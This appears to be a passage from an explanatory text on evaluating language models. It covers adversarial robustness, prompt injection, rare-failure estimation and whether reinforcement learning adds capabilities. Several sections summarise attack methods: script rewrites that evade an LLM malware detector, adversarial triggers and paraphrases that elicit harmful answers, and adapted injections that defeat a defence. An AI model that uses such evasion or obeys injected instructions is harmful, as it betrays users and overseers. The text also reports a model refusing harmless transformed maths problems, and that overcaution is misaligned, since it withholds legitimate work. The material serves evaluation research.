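These tests applied prepared or random changes instead of searching for the worst one for each model. An adversary choosing from the same set could probably cause more failures.

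### A classifier that misses rewritten scripts

Fine-tuning can improve accuracy on standard inputs while creating new weaknesses. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter chat models as detectors of malicious PowerShell scripts. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the other was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model from the same Llama family with extra training on cybersecurity. According to Cisco, where Fetterman works, that training did not specifically target PowerShell classification.

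On 74 matched pairs of malicious and harmless scripts in standard form, Foundation-Sec scored 100% and Llama 95.3%. Llama's errors were all harmless scripts that it flagged as malicious. Fetterman then took malicious scripts that the detector had classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they did. Foundation-Sec labelled 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts harmless, while Llama missed none.

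Fetterman's results identify weaknesses but do not measure how common they are. All 19 misses came from six rewriting techniques, which accounted for 26 of the scripts. The average miss rate was 12%, but four of the techniques succeeded every time. Fetterman tried each of those four on only four scripts, and a technique that worked half the time would still succeed on all four scripts one time in 16.

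Fetterman examined the model's internal computation to find out why it missed these scripts. Each of the model's 32 layers contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result. Both add their output to a running set of numbers that later layers use.

Four attention heads in layer 12 carried much of the evidence that a script was malicious. In tests on 293 matched pairs, replacing their activity removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious" and changed the verdict in 87 cases. When Foundation-Sec missed a rewritten script, these heads still responded to the malicious content, but feed-forward blocks before layer 13 added a competing signal that made the combined signal favour "harmless". In Llama, the combined signal for the same scripts still favoured "malicious".

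The model had therefore detected relevant evidence that its final answer did not reflect. Whether security training alone caused the problem is less certain. Llama's initial scores favoured "malicious" by a wider margin (8.15 on average, compared with 3.75 for the other model), so a rewrite had to shift its score further to change the verdict. The two models also had different instruction training.

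### Refusals and injected instructions

Trained refusals can also look reliable on average but fail in the worst case. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, measured how well chat models resist adversarial triggers, which are strings of tokens found by automated search to produce unsafe answers. Models trained for safety only by supervised fine-tuning refused a range of unsafe requests but were highly susceptible to triggers. Most triggers found for these models also worked on new requests from five other domains. Models trained by preference optimisation, which compares better and worse answers, were extremely hard to break even when the search targeted them directly.

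A test with plain requests could have rated both groups as safe. The comparison doesn't prove that preference optimisation caused the difference, because released models also differ in their original training and safety data. A model that resists one kind of search for adversarial prompts may not resist another.

Sampling adds a second source of uncertainty. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads, such as an email, contains an instruction the user never gave. The agent should treat the instruction as data and continue with the user's task. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a general chat model, on 300 prompts at three decoding settings. The table gives the attack success rate, as defined earlier.

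| Decoding | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% | 40.3% to 51.7% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 48.4% | 42.7% to 54.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 52.1% | 46.4% to 57.8% |

The rate rises with temperature, but the intervals overlap. If the samples were independent, the 6.1-point gap between the first and last rows would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real effect. Comparing outcomes prompt by prompt might give a clearer answer. Top-p also changed between rows, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

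The prompts themselves mattered more than the temperature, since nearly half of the attacks succeeded even with greedy decoding.

Being better at ordinary tasks did not make models more resistant to injected instructions. In a separate test of Qwen-2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter version completed more of the ordinary tasks than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but it also followed injected instructions more often (47.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%). The 14-billion-parameter version followed them 42.5% of the time.

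Attacks adapted to a defence succeed against it more often than attacks from a fixed test set. Yu and colleagues tested a defence on Llama-3.1-8B that lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 32.5% to 19.5%. It gave no protection against adapted attacks, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without the defence and 27.4% with it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to reduce these failures by making the search for them part of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the training prompts as they stand. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each prompt:

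minimise over θ: average over x of [ max ℓ(x, δ; θ), taken over all δ in D ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. In practice, developers approximate this in a loop:

1. Take a set of training prompts and search for changes that make the current model fail.
2. Pair each changed prompt with the response the model should have given.
3. Train on these pairs, usually mixed with ordinary examples.
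4. Search again, because the updated model may have different weaknesses.

*Seirênes* (2026) applies adversarial training to reasoning through self-play, with distractions that evolve during training. Adversarial training differs from adding a fixed list of hard examples because it repeats the search for them, which takes a lot of computation. If the search allows up to 20 revisions per problem, as in the work of Rajeev and colleagues, the model may have to produce 20 answers to yield one training example.

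Training on a fixed list of attacks protects mainly against attacks similar to those on the list, as Lyu and colleagues found when they added safety examples to their training data. A repeated search can cover more kinds of attack, but only those in the set D that it explores.

The defence tested by Yu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of how well protection extends to new attacks. It adjusts the model's internal state, without changing its weights, along a direction that distinguishes past successful attacks from failed ones. For agents using the messaging service Slack, it lowered attack success from 34.6% to 21.2%. When they built the defence without one family of attacks and then tested it on that family, attack success averaged 24.6%. The defence therefore kept about three quarters of its benefit against unfamiliar families, although this fixed defence failed against attacks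 adapted to it.

Making a model more robust can also worsen its ordinary performance. In image classification, where adversarial training has a longer history, it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In a chat model, it may cause unnecessary refusals. Suppose a service receives 990 harmless requests and 10 attacks. If training reduces the number of successful attacks from five to one but raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 3%, it prevents four harmful answers but causes about 20 extra refusals. A maths model trained to ignore suggested answers might also start to ignore useful hints. A fair evaluation therefore reports ordinary accuracy, resistance to the kinds of attack used in training, and resistance to other kinds.

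Fixing known failures can create new ones. Fetterman tried the simpler remedy of telling Foundation-Sec to judge a script by its overall purpose. This eliminated the misses for one rewriting technique, but misses rose from 5 to 12 in a group of 43 other rewritten scripts.

### Does failure under attack mean the capability is missing?

When a model solves a problem but fails after someone adds text, the added text may have made the task harder. The clearest examples come from *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which altered problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 using 13 reversible transformations, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo the transformation, and the mathematics stayed the same.

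The best proprietary models were largely resilient, but open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some transformations. A model could fail this test without being weak at mathematics, because decoding the text can introduce errors and uses up tokens, and responses that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens counted as failures. Golikov and colleagues nevertheless regard the difficulty as unchanged, because a person with pen and paper could easily decode the text. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused many of the transformed prompts, which lowered its score whether or not it could solve the problems.

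Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding step by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. Accuracy on that problem still fell for open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models' work on the earlier problems seems to have interfered with a skill they could use when given the last problem alone.

Added text may also make a model fail at a problem it can otherwise solve. In one example from Rajeev and colleagues, R1 correctly found a triangle's side to be 61 in a response of 2,346 tokens. When the prompt also included a question about whether the answer could be around 175, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and settled on 175, citing the suggestion.

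Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested this explanation by intervening inside Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer chat model. They added a plausible but irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems. As a control, they wrote neutral clauses of similar length containing the same numbers. They selected 346 pairs in which the model succeeded with the neutral clause and failed with the distracting one, so the extra length and numbers could not explain the failures.

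They next replaced the model's internal representation of the distracting question with that of the neutral one, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that the model chooses which operations to perform between these layers, so the distracting clause had apparently disrupted this choice before the model did any arithmetic.

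Qu and Gomes then identified 134 attention heads in those layers that counteracted the distraction. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures, while doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere corrected 19%. The intervention added no mathematical knowledge, so many of the recovered answers must have depended on skills the model already had. The 19% suggests that some failures were so marginal that almost any disturbance could reverse them. The experiment does not show what caused the remaining failures, because doubling the output of all 134 heads is a crude repair. A practical repair would also have to avoid spoiling correct answers.

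A tester without access to a model's internals can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The tester can add neutral text of the same length to see whether extra text alone causes the failure. The tester can also ask the model only to decode a transformed problem, then give it the decoded text in a new conversation. If the model succeeds at each step separately but fails at doing them together, the problem is combining the skills.

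A model may retain a skill and still be inadequate for the job. Few people who ask for help with arithmetic add sentences designed to mislead, so a claim that a model can do ordinary arithmetic can still hold if it fails on such prompts. But people who write malicious scripts do try to avoid detection, so rewritten scripts are typical inputs for a detector. Foundation-Sec's 19 misses therefore count against a claim that it can detect malicious scripts, even though the relevant evidence was still present inside the model.

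## How can rare failures be estimated from a limited number of samples?

An adversary finds rare failures by searching for them. Ordinary users also come across them, because they send so many prompts, and a developer has to estimate how often from far fewer tests. If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is the formula for pass@k with failures in place of successes. Suppose p is one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of revealing a failure, but a million queries will produce about ten on average, and are almost certain to produce at least one.

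### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures doesn't show that p is zero, but it limits how large p can plausibly be. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million queries. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure.

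The tests must also be independent draws from the queries that users will send, so repeated answers to the same few prompts don't count as separate tests.

Comparing the failure rates of two models is just as hard. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test instead. Two thousand samples from either the base model or the fine-tuned one typically contained no failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15% for both. It took a few hundred thousand samples to show that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

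### When the probability differs between prompts

An average failure rate predicts how likely failures are across fresh prompts but, as with attack success rates, doesn't show whether repeating one prompt will eventually cause a failure. If a model fails once in 1,000 queries on average, 1,000 prompts drawn at random and tried once each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. This is true whether all prompts are equally risky or one in 1,000 always fails and the others never do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives separate formulas for fresh prompts and for repeated attempts at one prompt.

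Repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a single attempt misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five chat models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, first once each with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. An automated judge labelled the answers, and its false alarms would accumulate over 10,000 samples, so the 10,000-sample figures may be inflated. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rare.

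If a prompt produces the behaviour with probability p on each independent try, the chance that k tries all fail to produce it is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. The average of this chance over many prompts can fall much more slowly. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(k + 1), so 10% of prompts have still not produced the behaviour after nine tries, and 1% after 99. If p were 0.5 for every prompt, only 0.2% would remain after nine. The decline slows when p varies because prompts with large p tend to produce the behaviour early, leaving mostly those with small p.

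Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version. If the density of p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, then for large k

−log(average success rate within k tries) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

When few prompts remain unbroken, the left side is close to the share that remain. With b at 0.3, ten times as many tries would halve that share. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in pretrained Pythia models solving 128 maths problems and in attacks on chat models using 159 harmful requests. Success on each problem or request followed the exponential formula, while average success mostly followed a power law. The average for the chat version of Llama 3 8B did not, because attackers broke its refusal of every request within their budget, so there was no group of highly resistant requests to slow the rise in average success.

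*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a clean power law, and attributes a reported late switch to exponential behaviour to small datasets. Any fixed test set has a most resistant prompt, and after enough attempts that prompt alone determines the curve. A power law fitted to 159 requests may therefore not hold for large numbers of attempts.

To predict results for more tries, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the values of p instead of fitting a line to the averages. The fit includes prompts with no successes as a group whose p is probably below one over the number of samples. On synthetic data with a known exponent b, this method reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten. On real data, where the true exponent is unknown, they could show only that the two methods broadly agreed.

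### Forecasting the worst prompts

Rare failures also appear when users send a larger variety of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of n deployment prompts will be from a much smaller number of test prompts, m. The method works as follows:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
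2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all prompts that would score higher. For the i-th highest score this is roughly i/m.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the level that one prompt in n exceeds. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

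The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics which shows that the highest values of many different distributions follow one of a few standard shapes. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has p above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.02. The forecast is then 0.11 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.29 for the worst of 100,000, although very few of the test prompts failed even 2% of the time.

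Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can compute. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

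| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 to 500,000 answers | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail forecast was clearly better, but its error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by far more. The tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. This matters because underestimates give false reassurance. Increasing the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the tail method's average error by 0.68 but hardly helped the normal fit.

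In a more realistic but smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p for Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 answers per prompt and checking for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would have p above 0.5 were correct 75% of the time. None of the experiments extended the line by more than three orders of magnitude. A forecast for billions of prompts would have to extend it much further, with no data to check it against.

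### When the assumptions fail

The forecast assumes that the test prompts resemble those in deployment, that the tail keeps its shape, and that nobody is searching for failures.

Even a random sample of real prompts may miss rare, especially dangerous ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, while a million deployment prompts will include about 100. The line then describes only the milder prompts, so its forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this on real user prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of prompts can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures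 and still have very different worst cases, so checking their overall similarity offers little protection.

OpenAI has tried to make test prompts more representative by having a new model answer real past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), this method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases where its rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the study used about 1.3 million conversations, and OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage. For smaller changes, assuming the previous model's rate was usually more accurate. The method counts failures directly, so the rule of three still applies, and a million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of three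 failures per million.

The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies beyond the test data, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum show that chance also pushes the forecast upwards when the line is fitted to ten scores, even if the true tail is straight. This may help explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

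The forecast fails when attackers search deliberately, because n no longer measures how many prompts they have effectively explored. Jones and colleagues' simulated attackers never adapted their prompts to the model's replies. Even a crude search could find much more effective prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 0.28 under the worst paraphrase. An attacker who found that wording would need only two or three tries. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gains somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

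### Making rare failures easier to count

Tail forecasts need a value of p for every test prompt, and sampling is a slow way to measure small ones. Importance sampling is faster. The tester draws answers from an altered model, q, that fails more often, and corrects for the alteration:

estimate of p = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is a failure and 0 otherwise, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure.

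Angell and colleagues made the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations to weaken refusals. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They then used estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. The split was random, so nearly every original request had paraphrases in both groups, which made this an easier test than predicting the response to new requests.

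Importance sampling gives poor estimates when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives the example of a model that occasionally calls users "buffoon". If the less safe version tends to say "numbskull" instead, sampling from it produces more uses of "numbskull" but doesn't help estimate how often the original says "buffoon".

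Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, reduces this problem by extrapolating instead of reweighting. It exaggerates the reverse of what fine-tuning did:

log p(α) = log p(base) + α × [log p(base) − log p(fine-tuned)] + constant

This formula sets the probability of each next token. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and larger values go beyond the base model until failures become common. The tester picks a suitable α by measuring how far the outputs have drifted, which requires no labels, and then labels 1,024 answers at that setting. The tester uses the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolates back to α = −1 to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

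Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as about one in 100,000. On one coding task, the altered model never wrote the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote. On that task, importance sampling gave an estimate about 75 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. ALE's estimates for two other targets were eight times too low and five times too high. All the tests used one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method requires token probabilities from both models.

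*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that a tester could use without a second model. It samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts the budget towards partly written answers whose internal representations suggest a coming failure. The best method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on very small models, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A method that tended to overestimate ranked best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, while a less biased one usually ranked best when it treated both errors alike.

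Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalise the error in forecasting failures in the deployment set from the test set. They tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, instructed never to reveal a password. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced the risk of a leak. Their main method blocks any change that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. Without this safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

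## Does fine-tuning create capabilities or make existing ones appear more often?

Rare successes, like rare failures, are more likely to appear when a model is sampled many times. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually look incapable in a test with one attempt per problem, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 60%, the model effectively gains a new capability for a user who accepts the first answer, but little changes for a user who can generate 256 answers and check them all.

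How much a test of the base model can reveal depends on whether training adds capabilities or only brings out existing ones. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a capability the model already has may take very little data or computing power to bring out, so people with few resources might be able to do it. Teaching a capability the model lacks takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

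### One attempt against hundreds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities appear more often. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with their fine-tuned versions on six benchmarks. They drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 contests. They also tested chat and reasoning models before and after further training for code or mathematics with images.

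With one attempt per problem, the fine-tuned models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually moved ahead. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its fine-tuned version with 128 attempts per problem. The results for code and images followed the same pattern.

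In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
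| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because pass@1 measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while pass@256 measures how many problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02 on each attempt. If training changes these to 0.80 and 0, pass@1 rises from 0.06 to 0.40, while pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.5.

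The lists of solved problems show a similar pattern, with the base model solving nearly every problem that the fine-tuned model solved. On AIME 2024, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the fine-tuned model solved 20, including only one that was not among the 23 solved by the base model. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also calculated the probability that the base model assigned to the fine-tuned model's solutions. By this measure, those solutions resembled the ones that the base model was most likely to write.

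Training on another model's output had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues' argument therefore applies to reinforcement learning as practised in 2025, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and not to fine-tuning in general.

Their evidence is stronger for the claim that most gains come on problems the base model sometimes solves than for the claim that training narrows what a model can solve. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, every trained model solved slightly more MATH500 problems in 256 attempts than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The 5.2-point loss on the new Omni-MATH problems after 450 steps is harder to dismiss, since it amounts to about 43 problems.

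### Why training might stop at what the model can already do

The usual algorithm in these experiments, group relative policy optimisation, learns by comparing several answers to the same problem. The model writes G answers, each with a reward r of 1 or 0, and each answer receives an advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every answer fails, r equals r̄ for all of them and the problem gives the model nothing to learn from.

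Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often this happens. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. A group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of providing a useful comparison when p is 0.1, but only a 0.8% chance, or about one group in 125, when p is 0.001.

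This explains why training struggles to reach new problems, but not why a model would stop solving problems it could solve before. In the ideal solution described at the start, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a correct answer on every training problem, which would raise pass@k for every k. Yet in the table above, pass@256 fell even on the training problems. Actual training must depart from the ideal, probably because it samples only a few answers per problem and because a weight change that helps on one problem also affects others.

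Loss of variety accounts for part of the fall. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a fine-tuned model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. It then solved slightly more problems at large k, but still fewer than the base model.

### Sampling the base model differently

If reinforcement learning mainly makes probable solutions more probable, changing the decoding method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling whole answers in proportion to p(x)^α instead of p(x), where p(x) is the base model's probability for answer x. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

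Lowering the temperature differs from sharpening whole answers because it sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with either of two tokens. Token A has probability 0.4 and leads to only one complete answer. Token B has probability 0.6 and leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, A has a weight of 0.4² and B has a weight of 0.6², so the model picks B 69% of the time. Sharpening whole answers with α = 2 gives A a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so the model picks A 57% of the time. Sharpening whole answers favours a token that leads to one likely answer over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

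Nobody can list every possible answer and its probability, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution with a standard statistical method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions' sharpened probabilities, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each. It always keeps a rewrite that compares favourably and sometimes keeps one that does not.
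4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

On MATH500, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. HumanEval measures how far that training carried over to programming.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
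| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, sharpened sampling of the base model recovered 87% of the gain from training, while lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. Compared with low-temperature sampling, training added 9.5 points and sharpened sampling added 5.8, or 61% as much. The measured gain from training therefore depends heavily on how the tester samples the base model. The Phi results are a weak comparison because training barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

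*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later found much smaller benefits from sharpened sampling. It sampled the base models at a temperature of 0.6 from the start. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 84.4%, while sharpened sampling raised it to 73.5%, or 18% of the gain. For two other models, sharpened sampling recovered 19% and 27% of the gain. It brought no consistent improvement on the harder AIME problems, where the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The approximation may therefore have worked poorly on long solutions, and a better sampler might recover more.

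To find the decisions that did produce the gain, Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B-Base write each solution but substituted the fine-tuned model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The models' choices differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per solution. The substitutions raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the fine-tuned model's 19.3%.

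Some of the gain was surprisingly superficial. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the fine-tuned model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own top choice at the other positions where the two models differed gave 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore depended on what the fine-tuned model chose at those positions. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to copy the fine-tuned model's habit of pausing to check, lowered the score to 4.5%.

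With 256 attempts, the base and fine-tuned models solved nearly the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the fine-tuned model had a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its lead over the base model included zero. Training had apparently taught the model useful choices but also made its attempts less varied, so the benefit did not appear in its own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove the base model could not have found the solutions.

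### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When k is large, a model can succeed by guessing. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so one random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. The base model's success at k = 1,024 could therefore be partly due to luck.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that ordinary pass@k hides improvements in reasoning because it gives the base model credit for faulty solutions. The paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It argues that training with rewards for final answers still promotes correct reasoning.

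To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the fine-tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six and the fine-tuned model for four of six. The researchers also removed 12 AIME problems that the base model seemed able to guess, and the pass@k curves kept their shape. In programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests, the base models also caught up with the fine-tuned ones. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole pattern, although the hand-checked samples are small and one sound solution among hundreds of attempts is a lenient standard.

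### Longer training and outside help

Another objection is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), which Cai and colleagues cite among the more optimistic studies, reports that prolonged and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, more training steps narrowed that range, so any benefit must depend on both how long the training lasts and how the developer controls it.

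Cai and colleagues took a more direct approach to problems that gave the model no successful attempts to learn from:

1. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never.
2. They chose 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what it could solve and fine-tuned it on worked solutions by a stronger teacher model.
3. They applied reinforcement learning to a range of problems that was hard but still produced some successes.

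They repeated this for three rounds with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested the results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these, but failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

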